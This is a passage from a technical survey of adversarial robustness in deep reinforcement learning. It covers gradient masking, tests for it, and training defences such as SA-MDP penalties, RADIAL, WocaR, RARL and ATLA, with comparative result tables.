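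The policy-gradient classifier's 11.96% is therefore its accuracy after all four attacks. Square Attack itself lowered it by 1.77 points, from 13.73%, and lowered the supervised classifier's accuracy by 1.98 points. Run alone, Square Attack might have left an accuracy anywhere from 11.96% upwards, so the figure cannot show that Zou and colleagues' classifier has no advantage against query attacks, although they take it as proof. *Less is more*, by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, remarks that the contributions of AutoAttack's separate components have not been explored enough. The transfer result, which does not depend on any of this, is the best evidence of masking in Zou and colleagues' study.

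#### Small and unstable gradients

Zou and colleagues attribute PGD's failure to the size of the gradients and how often they change direction. During the attack, the gradient's length was about 0.6 for the supervised classifier and 0.1 for the policy-gradient classifier. Each PGD step had a length of 0.3, so to a first approximation it raised the loss by 0.18 on the supervised classifier and 0.03 on the policy-gradient one. Before the attack, the average gradient lengths were much closer, at 2.16 and 1.95.

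They measured the stability of the direction by the cosine of the angle between successive gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite ways. It was about 0.8 for the supervised classifier, and fell as low as −0.2 for the other. The distance that PGD covers depends on these angles:

$$\|x_T-x_0\|^2=\sum_{i}\ell_i^2+2\sum_{i<j}\ell_i\ell_j\cos\theta_{ij}$$

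Here ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the length of step i and θ<sub>ij</sub> is the angle between steps i and j. If all steps point the same way, the attack reaches the limit of 7.0 in 24 steps. If the directions are unrelated, the cosines average out to zero, and all 250 steps move the attack only about 0.3 × √250 ≈ 4.7 from the original image. If the steps partly reverse each other, it ends up even closer to the original.

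These measurements describe a failing attack well, but they do not show how hard the victim is to attack. Gradients would also point back and forth if a fixed step kept overshooting the top of a narrow ridge, and an attacker could fix that by taking smaller steps.

It is also unclear that reinforcement learning caused the difference. Zou and colleagues argue that different sampled labels push the network in different directions, even for the same image. Under their reward, a wrong label earns nothing and changes nothing, while a correct one produces exactly the supervised gradient. With ten classes and random choices half the time, the average update for an image x with correct label y is the supervised update multiplied by

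$$0.5\,\pi(y\mid x)+0.05$$

The method therefore gives less weight to images that the network gets wrong, and randomly determines which images count in each update. It doesn't change the direction in which any single image moves the network's weights. The policy-gradient classifier also trained for 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the supervised one, and kept a high learning rate to the end. Either difference could have affected the gradients. Control policies learn from rewards of many sizes, so the formula does not apply to them.

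The reversal was also much weaker in larger networks. With ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, the policy-gradient version had 66.93% accuracy on examples transferred from the supervised version and 75.44% on examples made with its own gradients. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gradient attack on this network was stronger, as expected, leaving accuracy at 32.15%, compared with 51.47% on transferred examples.

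Adversarial training helped the policy-gradient classifier, which then kept 30.88% accuracy on the transferred examples. It did not help the supervised classifier against PGD with the 7.0 budget. Both classifiers had trained on perturbations of at most 3/255 per value, or a Euclidean length of at most about 0.65, so this budget was far larger than anything in their training. On CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained supervised classifier did slightly better than the policy-gradient classifier under APGD-CE, with 19.02% accuracy against 17.95%, but slightly worse after all four attacks.

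### Simple noise and gradient attacks on control policies

In *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024) tested policies that control simulated robots and were trained without an adversary. They used five common training algorithms: PPO, TRPO, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), twin delayed DDPG (TD3) and soft actor-critic (SAC). The robots were Ant, HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Walker and Hopper. For every combination, they measured the percentage change in return, averaged over six random seeds with 100 episodes each.

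The black-box attacks were simple rules for adding noise to observations or actions. The size of the noise was either random, a fraction of the range of possible values, or a fraction of the current value. Its sign was the same as the current value's, the opposite, or random. None of these attacks involves querying the victim or learning from it. Noise with the opposite sign usually did the most damage. On Ant, however, adding noise with the opposite sign to the action often raised the return, perhaps because the original policies were far from optimal.

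Observation noise did more harm than action noise up to a budget of about 50%. Beyond that, the harm from observation noise levelled off, while the harm from action noise kept growing. Part of the reason may be that a 100% reduction sets a sensor reading to zero, which leaves no more information to remove.

The white-box attacks were FGSM and 25-step PGD, which perturb the observations, and the myopic action space (MAS) attack, which alters the action itself by following the gradient of the critic or of the action probabilities. The algorithms ranked differently under each type of attack.

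| Algorithm | Simple noise | FGSM and PGD on observations | MAS on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Among the most robust | About average | Large losses even with small budgets |
| TD3 | Among the most robust | Among the most sensitive | About average, with gains on Ant at small budgets |
| PPO | Intermediate | About average | About average |
| TRPO | Among the most sensitive | About average | About average |
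| DDPG | Most sensitive, mainly because of Ant | Among the most sensitive | About average |

Liu and colleagues warn against comparing the strength of the noise attacks with that of the gradient attacks. The noise budgets were percentages of the readings or actions, while the gradient budgets came from earlier papers, and only the gradient attacks used optimisation. The study therefore does not show that noise attacks were stronger than gradient attacks. However, a developer who tested only with noise would have ranked SAC near the top and missed its weakness to MAS.

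It is unclear how robust TD3 is. Liu and colleagues call it the most robust algorithm under both kinds of attack, but also list it among the most sensitive to white-box attacks. Their robustness score averages the change in return over all attacks and robots, and small MAS perturbations raised TD3's return by almost 100%, mostly because of the Ant robot. That gain may have offset TD3's losses elsewhere in the average.

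The white-box ranking also mixes the robustness of the policy with the quality of the attack. FGSM and PGD used the policy loss from each algorithm's training. For DDPG, this loss is the critic's estimate with the sign reversed, and for PPO, it weights each action's probability by how much better than expected the action turned out. Some policies may have looked robust because their loss was a poor guide to which perturbations would lower returns. Returns under white-box attack also rose and fell as the budget grew, which could be a sign of masked gradients, a poor loss, or both.

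### Tests for masked gradients

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of gradient masking: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, an attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails, random sampling finds perturbations that the gradient attack missed, or a larger budget does no more damage. They warned that the list may miss some cases. They devised it for classifiers, where a successful attack changes the label. For a policy, the tester should record the attack's loss as well as the return. If the loss hardly rises, the search is failing and the gradients may be masked. If the loss rises but the return stays high, the attacker has probably chosen the wrong loss, and better gradients will not help.

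The easiest way to test a gradient attack is to run it for more iterations. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, enough for the attack to converge. If the damage keeps growing, the shorter attack stopped too early. If it doesn't, the attack may still be stuck. Small-step PGD on the rippled loss, for example, would stay at 0.03 however many iterations it ran.

Raising the budget can expose that failure. With ε = 0.2 instead of 0.1, the highest loss within reach of the rippled example rises from 0.55 to 0.98, but PGD still stops at 0.03. Similarly, when Zou and colleagues raised the budget from 0.5 to 7.0, their classifier's accuracy under PGD fell only from 71% to 56%, while the supervised classifier's fell from 54% to 5%. For a policy, an unlimited observation attack should leave the victim with no higher return than it earns when every reading is zero, because the attacker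 could always send zeros.

Random restarts are a common addition to the 2018 list. On the rippled loss, small-step PGD finds the worst perturbation only if it starts above δ = 0.073, which happens in 13% of random starts. With ten restarts, at least one finds it about 76% of the time.

A transfer attack can work even when all of the victim's gradients are misleading, as long as the surrogate is smoother than the victim. If the surrogate had learned only the overall slope, L = 5δ, an attacker following its gradient would reach δ = 0.1. As with any transfer attack, success would show that the victim is vulnerable, but failure would not show that it is robust.

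The last test is an attack that uses no gradients. Athalye and colleagues suggested sampling at least 100,000 random points within the budget. The walker has 17 readings, so there are 2<sup>17</sup> = 131,072 ways to push every reading up or down by the full ε, and a developer could check all of them for a given posture. Images have too many inputs for this, so a structured search such as Square Attack is a better choice. The gradient-free attack should run on its own as well as after the gradient attacks, or its result will be as hard to interpret as the 11.96%.

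All these comparisons are harder for policies because returns vary from episode to episode. A tester who runs two equally strong attacks and keeps the lower return in each episode will overstate the damage, by about 0.56 standard deviations if the returns are independent and normally distributed. Picking the attack with the lowest average return and measuring it again on new episodes is safer.

A policy that passes every test may still have a weakness that the tested attacks missed. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack refutes a defence, so a defender has to show that none can succeed. They singled out adversarial training with PGD as a defence that did not seem to mask its gradients. Its developers had already run all the checks for masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues list, and it still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack.

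## Training against gradient-based perturbations

PGD training held up well for image classifiers, and from 2017 onwards researchers tried the same recipe on policies. The developer repeats four steps:

1. Compute a harmful perturbation of the current observation from the policy's own input gradient.
2. Give the policy the perturbed observation and let it act.
3. Record the action, the reward and the next state.
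4. After enough steps, update the policy with its usual learning method and continue against the updated network.

The developer already has the parameters, so the attack requires only extra passes through the network. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) describes a common version of this training, in which the policy trains first without perturbations and later with them. It also describes an alternative that minimises an upper bound on the loss under attack, without having to find any perturbation.

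Pattanaik and colleagues used the recipe in 2017 on the pole and car tasks and on two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah. They wanted policies that could cope with a heavier body or different friction. False observations make the policy act badly during training, so it gets practice recovering from bad situations. The researchers trained the policies with the default physical settings and tested them over a wide range of others, where the adversarially trained policies did much better than ordinary ones. These tests did not measure resistance to false observations.

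Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of training in 2020, and it mostly failed. Without an attack, their ordinary PPO walker earned 4,620 points, while one attacked in half of its training steps earned −11. On Pong, a DQN policy trained with half of its frames under attack still lost every point to ten-step PGD, and its score without an attack fell from 21 to 10. With DDPG, the lowest return under attack fell from 606 to 41 on Hopper and hardly changed on the walker. On each of the five DDPG tasks, the paper reports the same return without an attack for the ordinary and half-attacked policies, which looks like a copying error.

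### Why the recipe can fail

The PPO result is surprising because the training attack was weak. It lowered V(o<sub>t</sub> + δ), which reduced a fully trained walker's score by only about 30 points. The problem must have arisen while the policy was still learning.

A policy's actions determine its training data. In image classification, a perturbed photograph keeps its label, and the classifier's answer doesn't affect which photograph comes next. But a walker that stumbles at step 20 because of a false reading spends the following steps stumbling or on the ground, so it gets little practice at ordinary walking. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also mentions credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action caused a later reward. An attack makes this harder because a fall may result from a poor policy or from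 a false reading several steps earlier.

The critic is also unreliable early in training because its parameters start out random, so its gradient points the attack in an arbitrary direction. Zhang and colleagues note that a critic-based attack fails if the critic is poorly trained or has obfuscated gradients. The policy may therefore adapt first to perturbations that resemble noise and face well-aimed ones only after the critic has improved.

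Strong attacks can also remove the reward that the policy needs to learn from. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, a robot can recover from a badly corrupted observation, but on the bridge one wrong step ends the episode. If there is another route, attacks near the bridge can teach the policy to take it. If the bridge is the only route, a strong attack there makes the task impossible, and more training won't help. Zhang and colleagues' experiments do not separate these three causes.

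### What a policy can achieve with false observations

Zhang and colleagues formalized the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, an ordinary decision process in which the adversary may show the policy any state from the set B(s) in place of the true state s. The adversary's choice depends only on the current state.

In an ordinary decision process, some deterministic policy is at least as good as every other policy in every state. Zhang and colleagues proved that this can fail once an adversary controls the observations, and that sometimes no policy at all is best in every state. A small example shows why. Suppose a robot on a beam leans left or right, earns 1 point if it pushes against the lean and 0 if it doesn't, and the episode then ends. The adversary can make either lean look like the other. Let p be the probability that the robot pushes right when it sees a left lean,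 and q the probability that it pushes right when it sees a right lean. Its worst-case values are

$$\tilde V(\text{left})=\min(p,q),\qquad \tilde V(\text{right})=1-\max(p,q),\qquad \tilde V(\text{left})+\tilde V(\text{right})=1-|p-q| .$$

A robot that always follows its sensor (p = 1, q = 0) earns a reward of 0 in either state. One that picks a direction by coin toss earns 0.5 in each, and one that always pushes right earns 1 when it leans left and 0 when it leans right. No robot can earn 1 in both states, so the developer has to decide which states matter more.

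### Penalising changes in the action

Since a best policy may not exist, Zhang and colleagues aimed for one whose actions barely change under attack. Their theorem limits the loss of return by the total variation distance between the clean and attacked action distributions. That distance is hard to compute for most distributions, but it is never more than √(D<sub>KL</sub>/2), so they penalised the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. They also replaced the maximum over all states with a sum over the states that the policy visits in training. For a PPO policy with centre μ and fixed spread Σ, the penalty is

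$$\mathcal R(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big)^{\!\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big).$$

Training minimises PPO's usual loss plus κ times this penalty, where κ sets the weight given to robustness. The MAD attack changes the observation to maximise the same quantity that appears inside the penalty's maximum, and training then changes the policy's parameters to reduce it.

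During this training, the policy acts only on unperturbed observations, and the penalty is calculated separately on the states it visited. The method avoids all three problems above because the attack doesn't affect which states the policy visits, needs no critic and leaves the reward intact.

A DQN needs a different penalty because it always takes the action with the highest value. Zhang and colleagues penalised it whenever a false observation in B(s) could bring another action's value above the preferred action's value, or within a small margin of it.

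#### Finding the largest change

The developer can only approximate the maximum over false observations that each of these penalties contains. One way is to follow the gradient, using PGD for a DQN and noisy gradient steps for PPO and DDPG, whose penalties have no useful gradient at the true observation. The search may miss the worst perturbation and so underestimate the penalty.

Convex relaxation computes limits that the network's output cannot exceed for any perturbation in the budget. Interval bound propagation, the simplest version, starts with the range of each reading and works out the range of every unit, layer by layer. For the linear policy a = 0.8o<sub>1</sub> − 0.5o<sub>2</sub> + 0.1o<sub>3</sub> with ε = 0.1, it gives the exact limit on the action's change, which is 0.14 in either direction.

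In deeper networks the ranges are usually too wide. Suppose two hidden units both copy a reading of 0.5 and the network outputs their difference, which is always zero. With ε = 0.1, each unit ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and interval propagation puts the output between −0.2 and 0.2 because it treats the units as if they could vary independently. A gradient search gives a value at or below the true maximum, and a relaxation gives one at or above it. Minimising the relaxation's value guarantees a limit on the true maximum, but it may also penalise changes that no attacker could cause.

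The table compares both versions with ordinary training and plain adversarial training. Each cell gives the average return without an attack, then the lowest average return under the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried.

| PPO training method | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,168 / 734 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| Attacks in half of all steps | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
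| Attacks in every step | 6 / 4 | −113 / −115 | 141 / 113 |
| Penalty, gradient search | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| Penalty, convex relaxation | 3,704 / 1,224 | 4,487 / 2,076 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

The penalty raised the lowest return on all three robots, and on Humanoid it also raised the return without an attack. Gradient search did slightly better than relaxation, though the walker's returns varied by more than 600 points between episodes under the strongest attacks. Because PPO results vary between training runs, Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times per robot. Most of the penalised policies did better under attack than the ordinary ones.

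Relaxation can also guarantee that particular actions will not change. For the DQN policies trained with PGD, it could not guarantee a single action in any of the four Atari games, although these policies kept most of their score under PGD in three of them. The bounds may have been loose, or PGD may have missed harmful perturbations.

### Penalising overlap between bounds

Zhang and colleagues' penalty for PPO treats all changes of action alike, including harmless ones. RADIAL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, uses interval bounds to penalise mainly the changes that would cost the policy something. Its training loss is a weighted average of the ordinary loss and an adversarial loss. For a DQN that took action a in state s, the adversarial loss adds up the following quantity over the other actions y:

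$$D_y\cdot\max\!\big(0,\;\overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12D_y\big),\qquad D_y=\max\!\big(0,\;Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big)$$

Q̄ and Q̲ are the upper and lower bounds on an action's value over all perturbations in the budget. If y's upper bound is below a's lower bound, no perturbation in the budget can make the policy prefer y to a. The term ½D<sub>y</sub> adds a margin to this condition, and the factor D<sub>y</sub> gives more weight to worse actions.

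For example, suppose the chosen action has a value of 10 and two others have values of 9 and 2, each with bounds 3 above and below. The second-best action's range overlaps heavily with the best action's, since its upper bound is 12 and the best action's lower bound is 7. Its penalty is only 1 × (12 − 7 + 0.5) = 5.5, because its value is only 1 lower than the best action's. The worst action's upper bound is 5, so no attack within the budget can make the policy choose it. It still adds a penalty of 8 × (5 − 7 + 4) = 16, because the gap of 2 between its upper bound and the best action's lower bound is smaller than the required margin of 4.

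This version does not work for continuous torques, which have no separate actions to compare. For PPO, RADIAL instead uses a pessimistic probability in the usual loss. This is the lowest probability the policy could give an action under attack if the action turned out better than expected, and the highest if it turned out worse. An action with a probability of 0.4 and bounds of 0.25 and 0.6 would count as 0.25 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

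Both calculations need the victim's parameters, because the bounds pass through every layer, but neither requires running an attack. Oikarinen and colleagues do not call RADIAL a certified defence, because bounds computed on training states give no guarantee for states outside the training data.

They also used the bounds to test trained policies with discrete actions. To measure the greedy worst-case reward, the tester runs an episode and always takes the action that the policy rates lowest among those the bounds allow an attacker to cause. This requires no search for perturbations, but it only estimates the worst case, because loose bounds can include actions that no attacker could cause and a greedy choice can miss plans that take effect later, such as the walker's forward lean.

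### Learning the worst-case value

A policy can be fragile even if its actions barely change under attack. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, describe two policies that both reach home safely, one on a path beside a bomb and the other on a path far from it. A tiny change in direction is fatal only on the first path. Their method, worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR), trains a second critic to recognise such dangers. This critic learns the value

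$$\underline Q(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s')}\underline Q(s',a')\Big]$$

where A<sub>adv</sub>(s′) is the set of actions that an attacker could cause in the next state s′. In the two-step walking example, the worst-case critic gives the forward lean 9 points, where an ordinary critic gives it 19, and so ranks the lean below the clumsy step.

WocaR estimates these values without knowing the environment's transition probabilities or checking every false observation. For a PPO policy, one round of training works as follows:

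1. The policy acts without any disturbance, and the program records each state, action, reward and next state.
2. For each next state, bounds on the policy's output give the range of torques that an attacker could cause.
3. Fifty steps of gradient descent find the torques in this range with the lowest worst-case value.
4. The critic moves its estimate for the original action towards the recorded reward plus the discounted value of those torques.
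5. The policy is updated to favour actions with a high ordinary value and a high worst-case value.

The update also includes Zhang and colleagues' penalty, with more weight on states where a bad action would cost a lot.

WocaR needs white-box access for step 2, but it doesn't need an adversary that acts in the environment or learns from it, whereas ATLA has to train a second policy. A trained adversary may also fail to find the best attack, which makes the victim look safer than it is. Bounds can make the victim look less safe than it is, because they cover every torque an attacker could cause and may include others that no attacker could. That coverage may not be guaranteed in Liang and colleagues' PPO experiments. Their algorithm specifies interval bounds, but they write in their notes on the experiments that they used PGD, which can miss some of the torques.

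They tested policies with random noise, MAD, Robust Sarsa, a directly learned adversary and PA-AD. They trained 100 adversaries for each of the two learned attacks and reported the most damaging. Each cell again gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under attack.

| Training method | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | Ant, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
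| Ordinary PPO | 7,117 / −660 | 3,167 / 160 | 4,472 / 804 | 5,687 / −2,580 |
| Zhang and colleagues' penalty | 3,632 / 2,512 | 3,705 / 856 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 4,292 / −1,296 |
| RADIAL | 4,724 / 2,674 | 3,740 / 1,439 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 5,076 / 1,544 |
| WocaR | 6,032 / 4,269 | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

The walker trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty earned more than 3,600 points against MAD and Robust Sarsa but only 1,042 against PA-AD, so keeping each action steady was not enough to protect it from an attacker that plans ahead. WocaR had the highest worst-case return on every robot, though its walker earned less than the others when not under attack. PA-ATLA, a version of ATLA that trains against PA-AD, came closest on Ant, where its 2,986 points trailed WocaR by less than the variation between episodes. The WocaR walker learned to keep its body low, while the PA-ATLA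 walker hopped on one leg, which Liang and colleagues suspect is a sign of overfitting to one attacker.

| Training method | Hopper: steps | Hopper: hours | Ant: steps | Ant: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' penalty | 2 million | 3.0 | 10 million | 8.9 |
| RADIAL | 4 million | 3.2 | 10 million | 10.2 |
| PA-ATLA | 5 million | 5.2 | 10 million | 12.3 |
| WocaR | 2 million | 2.3 | 7.5 million | 8.7 |

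WocaR needed less than half of PA-ATLA's training time on Hopper and about 70% of it on Ant. It also finished sooner on Hopper than training with Zhang and colleagues' penalty for the same number of steps. WocaR computes a similar penalty and trains another critic, so part of that difference probably comes from the software. The times for Ant are uncertain because Liang and colleagues report four hours for WocaR in their text but 8.7 in their table.

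On Atari games, the DQN version of WocaR took 18 hours to train, compared with 17 for RADIAL and 35 for Zhang and colleagues' method. With ε = 3/255, its BankHeist score fell from 1,220 to 754 under PA-AD, while the other two scored about 500. On RoadRunner, it scored 8,239 under PA-AD, compared with 1,290 for RADIAL, but this was still four-fifths lower than its score of 44,156 without an attack.

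### Adjusting the strength of the attack

RADIAL and WocaR avoid showing the policy any attacks while it acts. In January 2026, Schott and colleagues returned to the plain recipe and changed the strength of the attack instead. They require every attack to leave the task partly solvable. If Q<sub>clean</sub> is the best value achievable without an attack and Q<sub>worst</sub> the best achievable under the strongest one, a policy adapted to the attack must still be able to reach

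$$Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q_{\text{clean}}-Q_{\text{worst}}),$$

where α is now a share between 0 and 1. With values of 100 and 20 and α = 0.6, for example, 68 must remain within reach. The rule applies separately in each situation, so it allows strong attacks on open ground and only weak ones on the bridge.

The value of α also affects which risks the policy learns to avoid. A safer route is preferable roughly when it improves the worst case by more than α/(1 − α) times what it loses in normal conditions. At α = 0.6 this factor is 1.5, so a detour that loses 10 points in normal conditions has to improve the worst case by more than 15.

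Nobody knows the best achievable values for a neural policy, so Schott and colleagues estimate them from a copy of the victim that lags slightly behind it. A critic predicts this copy's return for each possible attack strength, and the program picks the greatest strength that keeps the prediction above the threshold. It then draws the actual strength from an exponential distribution with a 1% chance of exceeding that limit, so the average attack has about 22% of the permitted strength. Schott and colleagues accept that this is cautious and suggest lowering α to compensate.

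The perturbation's direction comes from a one-step version of Zhang and colleagues' corrected critic-based attack, a white-box attack that follows the critic's gradient back through the victim's policy. The budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length. The main experiments used a length of 0.3 as the reference for the strongest attack. Spread evenly, this allows a change of about 0.07 in each of HalfCheetah's 17 readings.

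Schott and colleagues trained a HalfCheetah policy with SAC for 20 million steps without attacks, then for 30 million steps with them. When the attacks began, the policy could already run and its critic was no longer random, unlike early in training from scratch. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best.

Policies trained against a single fixed attack strength did well at that strength but poorly at much smaller or larger ones. Sampling the strength uniformly from a range gave broader protection. The reward-preserving policy with α = 0.6 did better than these policies at every strength in the main comparison, as well as without an attack. In further tests that included random perturbations and another gradient attack, policies trained for one strength sometimes did slightly better than the reward-preserving policy at that strength, but worse in normal conditions or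 under stronger attacks.

The evidence comes from one simulated robot and three training runs per setting. All the test attacks were random or used a single gradient step, and none planned ahead as PA-AD does. The walker trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty held up against MAD and Robust Sarsa, which also do not plan ahead, but not against PA-AD. The reward-preserving policy could therefore have a similar weakness.

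## Training against a learned adversary, with and without inside access

RADIAL and WocaR prepare a policy for attacks by computing bounds from its parameters. A developer can instead train a second policy to disturb the first and let the two improve together. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced RARL, in which the second policy pushes the body that the first controls.

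Pinto and colleagues worried more about the gap between simulators and real robots than about attackers. A walking robot trained on simulated carpet may later have to cross ice, and no developer can list every such difference in advance. They reasoned that most differences act on the robot like extra forces. For example, if part of a leg has mass m in the simulator but is 25% heavier on the real robot, a net force F accelerates the real part at F/(1.25m). The simulated part would accelerate at the same rate if a force of 0.2F opposed F. A policy that can cope with any push up to a certain size should therefore cope with many physical changes.

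### How RARL alternates the updates

At each step, both players observe the state. The victim chooses its torques, the adversary chooses its forces, and the simulator applies both. The adversary's reward is the victim's with the sign reversed. On Walker2D the adversary outputs four numbers, a horizontal and a vertical force on each foot. On HalfCheetah it outputs six, because it also pushes the torso. Training then runs as follows:

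1. Both policies start with random parameters.
2. The adversary's parameters stay fixed while the victim plays episodes against it and updates itself to raise its return.
3. The victim's parameters stay fixed while the adversary plays further episodes and updates itself to lower that return.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3, for 500 rounds in most of the experiments.

Pinto and colleagues used TRPO for both policies, and gave the adversary only black-box access to the victim.

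The ideal end point is an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its policy alone:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}R(\pi,\nu)=\min_{\nu}\max_{\pi}R(\pi,\nu)$$

Here R is the victim's expected return. Solving for the equilibrium directly takes far too much computation for neural policies, so RARL alternates between updating the victim and the adversary, as *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) also explains. But alternating updates are not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

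The limit on the adversary's force determines how pessimistic the training is. Pinto and colleagues compare this training to optimising the average return over only the worst conditions, such as the worst tenth. A stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller and worse share of conditions. A limit of zero gives ordinary training, and a very high limit makes learning unstable.

The comparison with a heavier torso is loose because an adversary can time its pushes. In one task, the victim balances a pole on a moving cart. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The victim then had to speed up further and risk running out of room, or let the pole fall. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) objects that RARL and its successors assume the right set of disturbances has already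 been chosen. If the set includes unrealistically hard ones, the victim prepares for conditions it will never meet.

*Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the adversary can converge faster than the victim, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. To counter this, the paper scores each disturbance by the cost it causes divided by the sum of its squared forces. Doubling the forces then raises the score only if the cost more than quadruples.

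Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds. Tested without any disturbance, the RARL policies had a higher average return than the TRPO policies on HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2D. The gap between the best policies was smaller. RARL's best Walker2D policy scored 5,854 points against 5,418 for TRPO's, but its best Hopper and Swimmer policies did slightly worse than TRPO's.

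"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) also tests each frozen policy against a new adversary trained to attack it. The RARL policies held up better than the ordinary ones, as expected after practice against the same kind of opponent. They also usually did better when friction or torso mass changed, which is a more informative test. On Hopper and Walker2D, the adversary had pushed only the feet and could not have exactly imitated a heavier torso, so some of the robustness must have carried over to a new kind of disturbance. However, the ordinary policies had trained without any pushes, and random pushes might have given part of the same benefit.

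*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies the scheme to small unmanned aircraft, using PPO instead of TRPO.

### Overfitting to one opponent

Pinto and colleagues let the adversary keep learning because a victim could overfit to a fixed one. But training against a single learning adversary can still leave the victim prepared for only one kind of attack. Suppose the victim is a robot that chooses a stance x between −1 (fully braced for a push from behind) and 1 (fully braced for one from the front). The adversary then pushes from behind (u = −1) or from the front (u = 1), and the robot loses (x − u)² points.

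If the adversary always pushes from the front, the robot learns the stance x = 1 and loses nothing. The adversary then switches to pushing from behind, and the robot loses 4 points until it moves to x = −1, after which the adversary switches back. This cycle can continue indefinitely, and whenever the developer stops it, the robot is ready for only one of the pushes. Its safest stance is x = 0, which loses 1 point either way.

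| Adversaries in training | Stance the robot learns | Loss to a push from the front | Loss to a push from behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, pushing from the front | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Three, two pushing from the front and one from behind | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.78 |
| Two, one pushing from each side | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A single adversary could in principle learn to choose at random which way to push, but its policy gradient favours whichever push currently does more damage. In 2020, Vinitsky and colleagues proposed training the victim against a population of adversaries instead. Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman used this approach in *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), with three adversaries that altered the victim's actions. They drew one at random for each of the victim's training episodes, so the victim could not prepare for a particular adversary.

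A population of adversaries helps only if its members differ. The robot learns no more from three adversaries that all push from the front than from one. If each adversary independently had an equal chance of settling on either side, all three would end up on the same side a quarter of the time. Drawing adversaries at random from the population does not prevent this.

Casper and colleagues mention two earlier projects on competing policies that had to rotate the opponents to prevent overfitting. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes fictitious self-play, in which the adversary mixes its latest policy with a model of its own past behaviour. It cites an earlier comparison in which this method trained the victim better than RARL did, without overfitting to the disturbances. The version of RARL in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality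 Curricula* rewards both players for acting unpredictably, which discourages the adversary from settling on one push.

### False observations instead of pushes

ATLA applies the same alternating scheme to observation attacks, using the directly learned adversary from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 experiments. For the walker, this adversary chooses 17 numbers per step instead of RARL's four.

Plain adversarial training with gradient attacks had left the PPO walker with a return of −11, whereas an ATLA walker earned 3,842 when it was not attacked. One likely reason is that ATLA's adversary also starts from random parameters. Sun and colleagues observe that early in training this adversary does about as much harm as random noise, so the victim has time to learn to walk before the attacks become strong. The adversary also learns from the returns the victim earns rather than relying on the victim's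 untrained critic.

ATLA's strongest version also includes Zhang and colleagues' penalty on changes in the action, and its victim has a long short-term memory (LSTM), a network component that carries information from one step to the next. Some of ATLA's robustness may come from these additions. A policy with memory can check a reading against earlier ones. For example, if the reported height of the torso rises by five centimetres in one step of 0.008 seconds, the robot would have to be moving upwards at more than six metres per second, so the reading is probably false.

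### Giving the adversary the victim's gradients

Sun and colleagues pointed out that ATLA trains against a black-box adversary even though the developer has full access to the victim. Their version, PA-ATLA, replaces that adversary with PA-AD, which uses the victim's input gradient. They compared the two methods on the same robots, budgets and attacks. For each method they trained 21 policies and reported the one with median robustness, so a lucky run should not have decided the result. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes.

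| Robot and training method | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Directly learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ATLA | 3,291 | 2,814 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Hopper, PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 3,145 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker2D, ATLA | 3,842 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| Walker2D, PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 4,024 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah, ATLA | 6,157 | 5,790 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
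| HalfCheetah, PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 5,961 | 5,226 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant, ATLA | 5,359 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant, PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

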